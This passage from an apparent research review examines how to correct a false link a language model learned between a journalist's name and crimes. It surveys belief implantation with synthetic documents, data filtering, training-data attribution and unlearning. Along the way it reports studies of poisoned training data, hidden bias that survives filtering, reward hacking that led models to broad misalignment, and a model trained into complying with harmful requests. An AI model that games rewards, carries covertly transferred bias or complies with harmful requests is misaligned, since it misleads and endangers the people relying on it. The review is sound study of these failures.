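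An even mix of true and false texts produced false answers in only about a third of cases, probably because the model had already learned the true answers in pretraining. In Lindt's case, the model has already learned the false association, so an equal number of correcting documents might not be enough, and the developer might see no improvement for some time.

The old preferences had not entirely disappeared. When Churina and colleagues replaced one hidden state in a retrained model with the corresponding state from the clean model, the model again preferred the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases. This worked less well where the false preference had become strong. The retraining used only these 52 facts, and the longest training damaged the models' writing, so the percentages may not apply to a large model trained on a few false documents among billions.

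### Would a repair be easier than an implant?

Slocum and colleagues implanted falsehoods rather than removing an existing spurious association, and teaching a model the truth would not necessarily be easier.

Their results give some support for this. On most measures, the probability that the unedited model gave to the false version of a fact accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in how well the implant worked (r² near 0.6). It is entirely plausible that a journalist has no criminal record. Lindt's correction most resembles the events before the end of the training data, which contradict something the model has learned but not its general knowledge, and new training documents worked well on those events.

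But the correction's plausibility to the model is what matters. If 400 reports have taught it to connect Lindt with murder, it may give the truth a low probability. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that synthetic documents steer a model predictably when they add a new association, but have unpredictable effects when they must override an old one. Their documents presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task to collect the reward without doing the work) as acceptable. The trained models spoke of it favourably, yet still became broadly misaligned when they later learned to do it, as if the old link between cheating and bad character had survived. That link is much broader than a fact about one person, so the result points to a risk in correcting such a fact but doesn't reliably predict the outcome.

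The most direct evidence comes from *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), which tested two repairs on models that had learned false capital cities. Further training on text that left out the false statements was not enough to correct the models. In one set of runs with Qwen, the number of prompts that produced the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Retraining from scratch without those statements is different, because the model would never have learned them. Training on the matching true statements suppressed the false answers, at least in reply to factual questions. The paper also reports that a correct factual answer did not guarantee a correct decision in a task that depended on that fact, which is the same gap that the generality tests are meant to detect.

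A true correction may also have side effects. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) found that training a model to contradict what it believes can make it more broadly misaligned, even when the training uses realistic facts from the news. Instructing the model to give the false outcome and never admit that it was false had a different effect from presenting a coherent story in which the outcome was true. The paper notes that true and false updates look the same to a model if they contradict what it knows. If so, a developer correcting Lindt's record should prefer documents that explain how the confusion arose over a simple instruction to call her a reporter.

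Researchers could study repair by implanting a false association with synthetic documents, then trying to remove it. Such a model would be an imperfect substitute for one that picked up the error from the news. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' activations before and after this kind of training and found signs of the new topic even when the models processed unrelated text. Amplifying the difference made a model trained on synthetic documents about cake answer a request for a joke about a barista with something like a baking manual. Adding unrelated text to the training data mostly removed these traces. An association that formed slowly among billions of other documents might leave no such trace, and might be harder to find and remove.

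### One model for any fact in the prompt

Document training needs a new set of documents and a new training run for every fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a model once so that it would accept any fact placed between special tags in its prompt. They trained their main model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about roughly 1,000 facts, with up to 500 documents per fact. They placed the fact that each document presupposed before it, inside the tags. They then tested the model on facts that had not appeared in training.

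An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the tags or the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate rose with the number of training facts:

- original model: 0.09
- 100 training facts: 0.65
- 10,000 training facts: 0.86

For comparison, Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 separate models on 10,000 documents each, one fact per model. The single model did nearly as well as these on indirect questions and estimates, except for events after its original training data ended. It did less well when challenged. When a user objected twice, it kept asserting the fact in 47% of conversations in one test, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Further training that rewarded it for not citing the prompt raised its rate to 55%.

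The single model trained on many facts was better at telling real things from imaginary ones than the separate models, each trained on one false fact. The researchers asked whether names they had made up, such as the mineral "orrenite", were real or fictional. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.8%. This rose to 34.3% after training on one false fact and to 11.6% in the model trained on many. All the models remained confident that real things were real. The researchers trained the separate models only on false facts, so it is unknown whether training on true documents about Lindt would have the same effect.

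In a larger model, with 27 billion weights, about 90% of answers followed the fact, but no more than 20% did so without citing the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger consider this a failure because they want the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge. Lindt would not object to the answer "According to the information provided, she is a court reporter." But a correction in the prompt works only while it is there, and Sutradhar and Roger regard the method as a research tool, not one for models in public use.

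### Judges, probes and the word "belief"

Most of these scores depend on another language model. In *Believe It or Not*, Claude 4 Sonnet read each answer and decided whether it fitted the false version of the world, the true one or neither. The researchers discarded the ambiguous answers:

belief rate = false answers / (false answers + true answers)

Suppose that 30 of 100 answers fit the false version, 10 fit the true one and 60 are unclear. The belief rate leaves out the unclear answers, so it is 75% (30 of 40). Sutradhar and Roger divide by all the answers and would report 30%, so the two papers' percentages are not comparable.

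The results also depend on the judge's instructions. An answer that did not mention the false fact generally counted as true on questions about consequences, but as ambiguous on estimates. An evasive answer about Lindt would therefore be a success under the first rule and would be excluded under the second. The list of facts also wrongly includes the June 2025 shooting of Minnesota lawmakers, which really happened, among the "false" events after the training data ends. This error affects the class of facts that was already least informative about the methods.

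Probes don't rely on the judge, but they can also mislead. The ordinary probe classified many prompted facts as true, yet the prompted models gave them up when challenged, so the two measures conflict on whether those models believed the facts. The stricter probe can make the opposite error and classify a fact the model believes as false. It may separate implanted facts from real ones by some quirk of the generated documents, such as their frequent use of words that express surprise. Slocum and colleagues accept that a model may still believe an implanted fact that a probe can distinguish from real ones.

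Researchers disagree on what "belief" should mean. Churina and colleagues mean a preference between two answers, which a model could have without acting on it. Sutradhar and Roger mean only that the model behaves as if the fact were true. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that implanting a belief through document training does not avoid the difficulty of establishing what a model believes, because checking whether the implant worked is much the same task as checking for any other belief. A model that states the implanted fact may be playing a role, or its answer may depend on the context.

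Slocum and colleagues tested for role-play by telling an unedited model to pretend that a false fact was true, then putting it in situations where the false answer would cause real harm. It often stopped pretending. The models trained on documents kept to the false fact much more often, at least when it was a subtle error or an event dated before the end of the training data. Role-play is therefore unlikely to explain the results for those facts. Dependence on context is harder to rule out, because no list of questions covers every context in which a user might mention Lindt.

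## Retraining experiments: removing the source documents

The most direct way to find out what a model learned from certain documents is to retrain it without them. If an answer disappears and nothing else has changed, the removed documents must have contributed to it. Few researchers can afford to retrain a large model, but such experiments go back to 2022.

### The first direct test

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, first examined how accuracy on trivia questions correlated with the number of relevant training documents. They counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both the question's main subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when roughly 10 documents were relevant, and more than 55% when 10,000 were.

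Questions about rare facts might be harder for other reasons, so the researchers also tested whether removing relevant documents makes a model's answers less accurate. They trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web text. Then they drew 100 questions from each range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every document relevant to any of them, and trained a second model on the rest.

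The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Accuracy changed little on questions with few, because the first model had rarely answered those correctly.

The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse in general. Kandpal and colleagues therefore looked only at the questions whose documents they had deleted, but that does not separate the effect of the missing documents from the effect of the shorter training. A third model, trained after deleting a random 30% of C4, would have. Their search was also imprecise. They read a sample of 300 documents that it had returned as relevant, and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained some, and 40% contained none.

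### Removing the documents about single facts

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) used less compute by going back to a saved intermediate version of OLMo 2, replacing some of the documents in the next stretch of training data, and repeating only that stretch. They chose facts that the model had first got right at the end of that stretch, such as the capital of France.

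Replacing every document that mentioned both the subject and the object changed 0.5% to 4.7% of the data. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always guessing the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either one changed 17% to 44% of the data and completely stopped the model from learning those facts. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case.

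Documents that name only the subject or only the object therefore seem to matter too. But the researchers did not change the earlier training data, so the model could already have been close to learning a fact before the part of training they reran. They also found that two runs on identical data gave different results, and repeated each run five times. A company that retrained one model and asked it about Lindt once could mistake random variation between runs for a successful correction.

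Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, included the random deletion that the 2022 experiment lacked. To test whether facts learned in English carry over to Persian, they took a 572-million-weight model trained on English and continued its training on Persian text from which they had deleted sentences about 500 facts. They then tested whether the model could pick each right answer from five similar options.

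| Change to the Persian text | Share of text removed | Right answers in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 46.6% |
| Deleted random sentences that named no subject or object | 7.8% | 47.2% |
| Deleted sentences that named both subject and object | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| Deleted all sentences that named the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| Replaced those sentences with neutral ones that named the subject | 8.1% | 28.0% |
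| No training on Persian at all | – | 26.0% |

Removing 8% of the text did no harm by itself. Deleting only the sentences that named both subject and object left much of the knowledge in place, probably because the two often appear in neighbouring sentences. A byline is an extreme case, because Lindt's name appears above the report and the crime is in the text below. Deleting only the sentences that name both would leave nearly all of her 400 reports untouched.

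After researchers deleted every sentence about a subject, the model still gave the right Persian answer for 39.9% of the facts it answered correctly in English, compared with 24.4% of those it got wrong in English. Some knowledge had therefore transferred between the languages. If Lindt's newspaper also published translations, removing only the originals might leave part of the association in the model.

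The neutral sentences lowered accuracy further. Oji and colleagues suggest that these sentences either gave the model a shallow idea of the subject, which weakened what it had learned from English, or did general damage because they were repetitive. If the first explanation is right, harmless mentions of Lindt might help weaken the false association, which would be a reason to keep the 30 other pages that mention her.

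### Filtering out a whole field

Most retraining experiments have targeted much more than a single fact. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a hazardous area of biology out of a model. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from general web text, and the last 50 billion contained more instructional and specialist material.

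Their filter began with a list of blocked terms, about 6,000 of them according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by the research group that led the work. A document with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training data, as about 90% did. The researchers handled the rest in two ways:

- The strong filter deleted all of them, which removed 8.42% of the documents from the first stage and 9.36% from the second.
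- The weak filter did the same in the first stage. In the second, it passed them to a small language model trained to recognise the unwanted content, and deleted only 4.96%.

Filtering increased the compute used by less than 1%. The filtered models made slightly more than one pass through their data, so they trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered model. This avoids the problem of the shorter training run in the 2022 experiment.

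The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about the hazardous field when they had to rate each answer separately. Their multiple-choice scores also fell, though less clearly, and are hard to interpret because a model can often guess from the form of the options. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original test, so the researchers removed items that other models could answer without seeing the question.

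The filtered models showed no noticeable loss in common sense, reading comprehension or knowledge of other subjects, apart from a slight drop in general knowledge with the strong filter. This is encouraging for a developer who has to delete a few hundred reports, but these tests would not detect that a model had forgotten the verdict in a local trial. O'Brien and colleagues warn that deleting so much text could have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

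EleutherAI then tried to restore the removed knowledge. After up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens from the removed field, the filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered one. For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking, which disrupts a finished model's processing of a topic, to the unfiltered model. Further training soon undid the effect, even when it used only unrelated Wikipedia text, which restored nothing in the filtered models. EleutherAI calls the filtered models resistant rather than robust, since any model would eventually learn the subject from enough good data.

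The papers and test questions for that subject and related fields cost more than $200,000 to prepare, and O'Brien and colleagues expect the difficulty of obtaining such data to slow down anyone who wants to restore the knowledge. Lindt's reports, by contrast, are on a newspaper's website, where the next web crawl would collect them for free.

The filtered models could still use the knowledge when it was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers. The filtered models did little better than chance without the summary, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they were given it. A chatbot retrained without Lindt's reports could therefore still misread a byline that it found through a web search.

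The researchers also tested whether adding documents with false information about the field worked better than filtering alone. It gave no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on the subject. They suspect that the documents, falsified one at a time, did not form a coherent account. A developer combining removal with corrective documents about Lindt would do better to base all of those documents on one consistent description, as Slocum and colleagues did.

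### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Deleting a whole document because of two unwanted sentences also discards the rest of its text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove a model's medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping its knowledge of biology. Their classifier used context to identify medical tokens, because "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term.

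They treated the marked tokens in two ways. With loss masking, the model reads them but does not learn to predict them. The training sum from pretraining gains a factor mₜ, which is 0 for a marked token and 1 for any other:

−Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

With token removal, a placeholder also replaces each marked token, so the model cannot use it to predict later words.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. To express the damage to medical knowledge, they asked how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well:

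slowdown = compute spent on the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same result

In models with 1.8 billion weights, token removal slowed the learning of medical text by a factor of more than 7,000, and document filtering slowed it by a factor of about 30. A model trained with token removal therefore predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

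The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology, a related subject, and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. Across a range of settings in a smaller model, token filtering reduced performance in biology less than document filtering did for the same reduction in medicine.

The method depends heavily on the classifier's accuracy. When the researchers switched some of its labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Marking more tokens compensated for poor labels but made the models worse in general. Rathi and Radford themselves call filtering pretraining data "a blunt instrument", because a classifier finds text related to a subject, which may not be the text that teaches a model about that subject.

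Token filtering would suit Lindt's reports, which contain one unwanted cue and much useful information. Loss masking would fail, though, if the developer marked only her name. The model would no longer learn to produce "Mara Lindt", but the name would still be in its input at the top of the page, and the model would learn to predict "stabbing" and "sentenced" after it. The developer would also have to hide the name from the model, which amounts to stripping the byline.

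### How to find the source documents

A developer who suspects Lindt's reports can search for her name, but developers often see only a strange answer and do not know which documents caused it. Training-data attribution methods are meant to trace the answer back to those documents, and they differ in what they compare.

Nadkarni and colleagues tested two text-search methods on multiple-choice questions by replacing the documents each method found and repeating part of the training. BM25 looks for shared words and counts rare ones more heavily, while DPR compares numerical summaries of meaning. In the 7-billion-weight model, accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 84.8% to 46.8% with BM25 and to 57.1% with DPR. BM25 also caused the larger drop in the other five comparisons. Neither method reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, which was 26.9% for the general-knowledge questions.

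An influence estimate asks how the answer would change if a document had counted slightly more in training. For a document d and an answer a to a question q, it is:

influence(d) ≈ ∇log p(a | q; θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(d; θ)

- Each ∇ is a gradient, a list of the directions in which changing the weights would make the text more likely.
- H describes how steeply the training loss curves around the present weights. It is far too large to compute for a language model, so methods such as EK-FAC approximate it.
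- A positive result means that the document made the answer more likely.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) checked such estimates by deleting the highest-ranked documents from a fine-tuning set and training again. Deleting documents chosen with EK-FAC changed the model's predictions significantly more than deleting random documents or those chosen by a simpler comparison of gradients.

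*DATE-LM* (2025) comes closer to correcting one false link. It planted false facts in training data, for example by changing Italy to Canada, and then deleted the ten highest-ranked examples for each name. The retrained model repeated the false facts less often than models retrained after simpler methods chose the deletions. However, the planted text stated the falsehood outright, whereas none of Lindt's reports says that she committed a crime.

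A probe, which the belief tests used to tell true statements from false ones, can also rank documents. The researcher fits the probe to text with and without the unwanted behaviour, then scores each training document by how far the model's hidden state for that document points in the direction of the behaviour. A developer can also ask another language model to read and judge every document.

### When removal failed and when it worked

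In 2026 two groups used these methods on unwanted behaviours in the OLMo family of open models and got nearly opposite results. Rosser and Lee, writing on the Alignment Forum, studied the fine-tuning that turns OLMo 3 into a chatbot. They added a small set of weights to the 7-billion-weight model, trained those weights on about 25,000 example conversations, and picked seven behaviours of the resulting chatbot, including putting words in bold, presenting both sides of a question, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

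For each habit, they ranked all the examples using a probe, other comparisons of hidden states, a language model as judge, and EK-FAC. They deleted the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model, and compared the result with deleting the same number of examples at random. Only refusals fell clearly more than with random deletion. After they deleted the top 10%, the model told users that their feelings were valid as often as before, even though fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word like "feelings". Removing the bold formatting from every example did not make bold answers less common either.

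The methods did work on a simpler problem. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 ordinary conversations with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misbehave on other subjects too. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to delete.

| How they chose the deletions | Bad examples deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
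| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Comparison of hidden states | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| Known source of each example | 100% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC found more of the bad examples than comparing hidden states did, but removing the examples it selected reduced the behaviour much less. The effect of removal therefore depends on which bad examples remain as well as how many.

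Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports a success on data that nobody had tampered with. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, examined a later stage of OLMo 2's training, in which the model is shown pairs of answers and learns to prefer one answer in each pair. After this stage, the 7-billion-weight model often complied with harmful requests it had previously refused when they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

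Goodfire used a probe to compare the model's hidden states for its answers before and after this stage, then to find training pairs in which the preferred answer differed from the rejected one in the same direction. The highest-ranked pairs were clearly faulty, because the preferred answer complied with a dubious request and the rejected answer refused it.

| Change to the 378,000 training pairs | Reduction in harmful answers |
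|---|---|
| Deleted the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Deleted all data from the 4 worst of the 20 models that had written the answers | 84% |

Deleting pairs did not hurt the model's mathematics or its ability to follow instructions, but swapping them slightly lowered its mathematics score. Running the finished probe over the data cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for using a language model as a judge.

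The two experiments probably had different results because the behaviours came from different stages of training. The number of deletions does not explain the difference, since Goodfire deleted about 8% of its data, less than the 10% deletion that barely changed most habits in OLMo 3. OLMo 2 refused the harmful requests until it was trained on pairs that rewarded compliance, so the cause was in the data that Goodfire could change. Most of the habits in OLMo 3 may have been in the model before fine-tuning began, because its earlier training included chatbot conversations. Rosser and Lee suggest that fine-tuning merely made it act as an assistant more consistently, and that the habits came with that role. In support of this, all seven habits except refusal also increased when they fine-tuned the model only on coding problems.

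The two groups agree on refusal, the one behavior that filtering clearly changed in OLMo 3. Their methods also differ in that Rosser and Lee used 1% of the usual fine-tuning data and trained only weights added to the model, so filtering might have a different effect in a full training run.

O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction between knowledge and tendencies. They note that filtering out toxic text has protected models less reliably than filtering out text about a scientific field. They suggest this is because precise knowledge comes from a small share of the documents, while a tendency such as rudeness does not depend on precise knowledge.

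The link between Lindt's name and particular crimes is specific and comes from 400 known reports, so it is a good candidate for removal. But the model's tendency to assume that a person named near a crime took part in it comes from crime reporting in general. Removing the reports about Lindt would leave that tendency in place, and the model could still apply it to any report that the search missed.

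### Influence without a name

All these methods assume that the responsible documents share something recognisable with the error. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) show in *Phantom Transfer* that this assumption can be false. They had a language model write short answers to everyday questions while favouring a particular person, country or religion, then deleted every answer that visibly referred to that target. Other models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour the target.

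The researchers tested 11 ways of cleaning the data, and none reliably prevented this. The methods included rewording every answer and using a judge that was told exactly what to look for. In the main comparison, no filter flagged more than 6% of the answers, although all of them came from the biased model. A classifier trained on examples of the biased text stopped the effect for one target out of four.

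A search for "Lindt" would find nothing in text like this. Her case is much less extreme, because nobody has tried to bias the training data against her. Draganov and colleagues also transferred an attitude, not a factual claim. The effect weakened as the share of biased answers fell, and in most of their experiments all the answers were biased. The effect might still matter if a developer trained a new model on text written by the old one. Deleting every mention of Lindt from that text would remove any false statements about her, but might leave a vaguer hostility towards her.

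### What removal would do for Lindt

These experiments mostly concern whole fields of knowledge or general behaviours, and the studies of facts deleted the documents for many facts at once. None removed the reports about one person to correct one false claim about that person. They show that removing documents can prevent a model from learning something, but that the model often still learns some of it if only the obviously related documents are deleted.

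A search that finds 95% of Lindt's reports leaves 20 in the data, along with the 30 other pages that mention her. The 2022 results allow a rough estimate of the effect of those 20. If BLOOM's accuracy rose evenly with every tenfold increase in relevant documents, it would be about 41% at 400 documents and 28% at 20, so removing 95% of the reports would eliminate only about a third of the effect. However, those results compare different questions, not one model before and after removal, and the answers were true. A model might need more documents to learn a false link that none of them states.

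The experiment with risky financial advice suggests the opposite. The judge missed 163 of the 6,000 bad examples, yet the retrained model gave no misaligned answers. However, those examples were diluted by thousands of ordinary conversations and made up less than 3% of the remaining data. Lindt's 20 reports would be diluted by only 30 other pages about her, so they would still make up 40% of the documents that name her.

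Deleting all 430 documents would be safer if the only aim were to break the link, since removing every mention worked better than removing co-occurrences. But the model would then have no information about her, and might output false information when a user asked about her.

Even a complete removal of the 400 reports would have costs:

- **True facts.** Besides what the reports taught it about the court and the town, the model would lose verdicts, sentences and defendants' names that no other outlet reported. Facts that many other documents repeat, such as the outcome of a nationally famous case, would probably survive.
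- **Lindt's profession.** Only the 30 other pages would still show that she is a reporter.
- **Unrelated documents.** If only 60% of the documents that a search returned were relevant, as in the 2022 experiment, deleting 380 of her reports would mean deleting about 250 other documents as well.
- **Training.** The developer would have to repeat pretraining and all the fine-tuning that followed. Even in the small OLMo 3 experiment, retraining took more time and money than finding the documents.

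A developer already planning to train a new model could avoid most of the last cost by leaving the reports out of that model's training data. Until the new model was ready, the current one would still produce text describing Lindt as a convict.

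## Unlearning experiments: undoing the documents without retraining

A developer who lacks the resources to retrain the model without Lindt's reports can try unlearning instead. In *Revisiting the Past*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) expect the computing time for unlearning to grow with the number of documents the model should forget (400 here) rather than with the size of the whole collection.

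### How the main methods work

Most methods change the weights to minimise a sum of two losses:

forget loss on S + λ × retain loss on a sample of D ∖ S

The forget loss pushes the model away from the source documents S, while the retain loss, weighted by λ, preserves its other behaviour.

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards, so that each next token of a document becomes less probable. It minimises this average over the T tokens:

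L(GA) = (1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

This loss has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. According to *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), the updates to the weights hardly shrink even after the model has stopped predicting the unwanted token. Gradient ascent alone quickly made the whole model useless.

One remedy is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. With θ₀ for the weights before unlearning, the usual version is:

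L = L(GA) on S + λ × average KL(p(· | x; θ₀) ‖ p(· | x; θ)) on retained text

The penalty grows as the model's predictions on retained text drift from the original ones. RESTOR tests a different method, also called KL, which increases the divergence from the original predictions on S and uses ordinary training on other text to preserve the rest.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) changes the forget loss itself. It compares each token's present probability with its probability before unlearning:

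L(NPO) = (2/β) × average log(1 + rₜ^β), where rₜ = p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ) / p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ₀)

Differentiating this loss shows how hard it pushes on a token compared with gradient ascent:

relative push = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

With β = 1, the push starts at 1 and falls to 0.18 when the token is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. NPO therefore has little further effect on what the model has already unlearned. If β is close to zero, the push stays near 1 and the method becomes gradient ascent again.

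### RESTOR: false facts about 50 people

Rezaei and colleagues built RESTOR to test whether unlearning restores the answers a model gave before it was trained on bad documents. They started with Llama 3 (8 billion weights) and 1,051 facts about 50 people from Wikidata. Before training on the bad documents, the model correctly answered 65.8% of the questions about these facts.

They then replaced many of the facts with plausible false ones and had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages, each with five false facts about one person. Every false fact appeared about 60 times. Most sets of passages also contained true facts about unrelated things. In one passage, the American politician Aaron Burr plays for the Miami Heat basketball team, and the next sentence names an architect of the Sydney Opera House.

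The researchers trained the model further on the passages, then applied each unlearning method to the corrupted model. They gave each method the passages and some general web text, but no true facts about the 50 people.

| Unrelated true facts per passage | Corrupted model | After gradient ascent | After KL | After NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.5% | 49.3% | 62.1% | 63.1% |
| 5 | 50.7% | 42.2% | 45.2% | 64.9% |
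| 10 | 49.4% | 32.7% | 41.8% | 62.8% |
| 15 | 50.4% | 34.9% | 47.5% | 64.0% |
| 20 | 45.7% | 35.3% | 42.0% | 63.4% |
| 25 | 44.5% | 38.0% | 44.7% | 63.9% |

NPO came within about three points of the clean model every time. Gradient ascent always left the model worse than it was after training on the false passages, and KL either helped little or made the model somewhat worse.

### Forgetting the false answer and recovering the true one

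The methods differed much less in how well they removed the false answers. The next table covers questions that the clean model got right and the corrupted model got wrong, for passages with 20 unrelated facts.

| Method | True answer came back | New wrong answer | Wrong answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73.4% | 20.2% | 6.4% |
| KL | 39.2% | 49.7% | 11.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 21.3% | 66.3% | 12.4% |

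All three methods removed the false answer in 87% to 94% of cases, but gradient ascent mostly replaced it with another wrong answer. In one example, the corrupted model called Nelson Mandela a musician but correctly gave his birthplace as Mvezo. After gradient ascent, it called him a writer and gave his birthplace as Johannesburg. Gradient ascent introduced errors in 32.1% of the facts that the corrupted model still got right, compared with 3.7% for NPO. A model that stopped calling Lindt a murderer could similarly start calling her a fraudster and get her birthplace wrong.

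The unlearning data contained no true answers, so the ones that came back must have survived in the weights. They came back more often for kinds of fact that the clean model knew well, such as citizenship, than for causes of death or awards. This suggests that unlearning is less likely to restore the true answer for Lindt than for Mandela. The model knew a good deal about Mandela before the false passages, but its training data has only 30 other pages about Lindt, so it may never have had a firm true answer to recover.

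NPO's success also depends on the model. In Mistral 7B, the false passages lowered accuracy from 52.0% to 35.0%, and NPO raised it only to 42.5%. When Rezaei and colleagues repeated the test in 2025, NPO raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 44.3% to 48.5%, still well below the 64.8% of a model without the false passages. It lowered OLMo 2's accuracy from 37.6% to 34.7%. Gradient ascent sometimes helps. In the original study, it raised Llama 3's accuracy from 39.8% to 53.3% when the passages were written from different prompts.

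The best method in the 2025 test uses an old checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before it saw the unwanted documents. The developer trains the checkpoint (weights θ₀) on those documents to get θ₁, then subtracts the difference from the finished model:

θ′ = θ − α(θ₁ − θ₀)

This brought Llama 3.1 back to 64.0% and OLMo 2 to 47.8%, close to the 49.8% of the OLMo model trained without the false passages. Using a checkpoint from about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier still gave 45.7%. Lindt's reports would be harder to undo this way. Developers usually shuffle pretraining data, so the 400 reports would be scattered through the whole run. Only a very early checkpoint would predate them all, and early checkpoints worked less well on another benchmark.

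### Why unrelated text matters

In the first RESTOR table, training on passages that contained only false facts hardly harmed the model, but training on the same false facts mixed with true ones lowered its score by up to 21 points. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that the extra text made the training more effective because the passages were longer and more varied.

Unrelated text also made the damage harder to undo. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of every token in a passage, including the true sentence about the opera house. When the researchers gave the methods only the short passages without unrelated facts, KL brought the most corrupted model to 58.7% instead of 44.7%, and gradient ascent brought it to 48.2% instead of 38.0%. NPO did slightly worse with the short passages, at 62.2% instead of 63.9%.

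*Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reports a similar effect with invented biographies. Removing a fact was harder if the model had learned it from a passage that also contained facts it should keep. Unlearning worked better after training on several paraphrases of each fact than on a single description.

Almost all the facts in Lindt's reports are worth keeping. A developer could not shorten the reports to the false part, as Rezaei and colleagues did, because no sentence in them is false. The nearest equivalent would be the byline followed by the words for the crime. Making "stabbing" less likely after the byline might weaken the link between Lindt and the crime, but it would also weaken what the model knows about the trial.

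### When the name is in the wrong text

One RESTOR experiment comes closer to a misread byline. Rezaei and colleagues took 3,107 passages from Wikipedia articles and replaced common names with those of five target people. For example, "John" became the musician Quincy Jones, and a biography of Beyoncé became partly about the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau. This put the targets' names into many texts about other people, without adding a chosen set of false facts.

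Accuracy on the five people fell from 67.3% to 30.9%. After unlearning, it was 32.4% with gradient ascent, 28.4% with KL and 31.2% with NPO, so no method meaningfully restored it. Lindt's name also appears in hundreds of texts about other people's actions. Her case may be milder because a byline is separate from the story, whereas the swapped names were the subjects of sentences. But if her association is more like this damage than like a repeated false statement, NPO's good results in the main experiment don't indicate how well it would work for her.

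The main results are harder to interpret because training on the false facts lowered the model's accuracy almost as much on people who were not in the passages. Accuracy fell from 66.3% to 48.7% on the 25 people the false facts were about, and from 65.0% to 50.3% on the other 25. The training seems to have disturbed how the model answered certain kinds of question, such as those about occupations, more than the facts it had learned about each person. NPO may therefore have repaired a general disturbance, which is a different task from removing the link between one name and one crime.

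### Editing a fact to a refusal

A developer can also use an editing method for unlearning by making a refusal the new object. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with ROME, AlphaEdit and other methods. When asked "Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*?", the edited model was meant to answer "I don't know" instead of "Jane Austen". The paper compared these edits with standard unlearning on 40 real facts from pretraining and 20 facts about invented contracts, which had been added by fine-tuning.

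The scores below measure the share of words in the original answer that Llama 2 still produced. They should be low for facts to forget and high for facts to keep. Before unlearning, the score was 0.82 for the pretrained facts and 1.0 for the fine-tuned ones.

| Method | Pretrained, to forget | Pretrained, to keep | Fine-tuned, to forget | Fine-tuned, to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
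| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on kept facts | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

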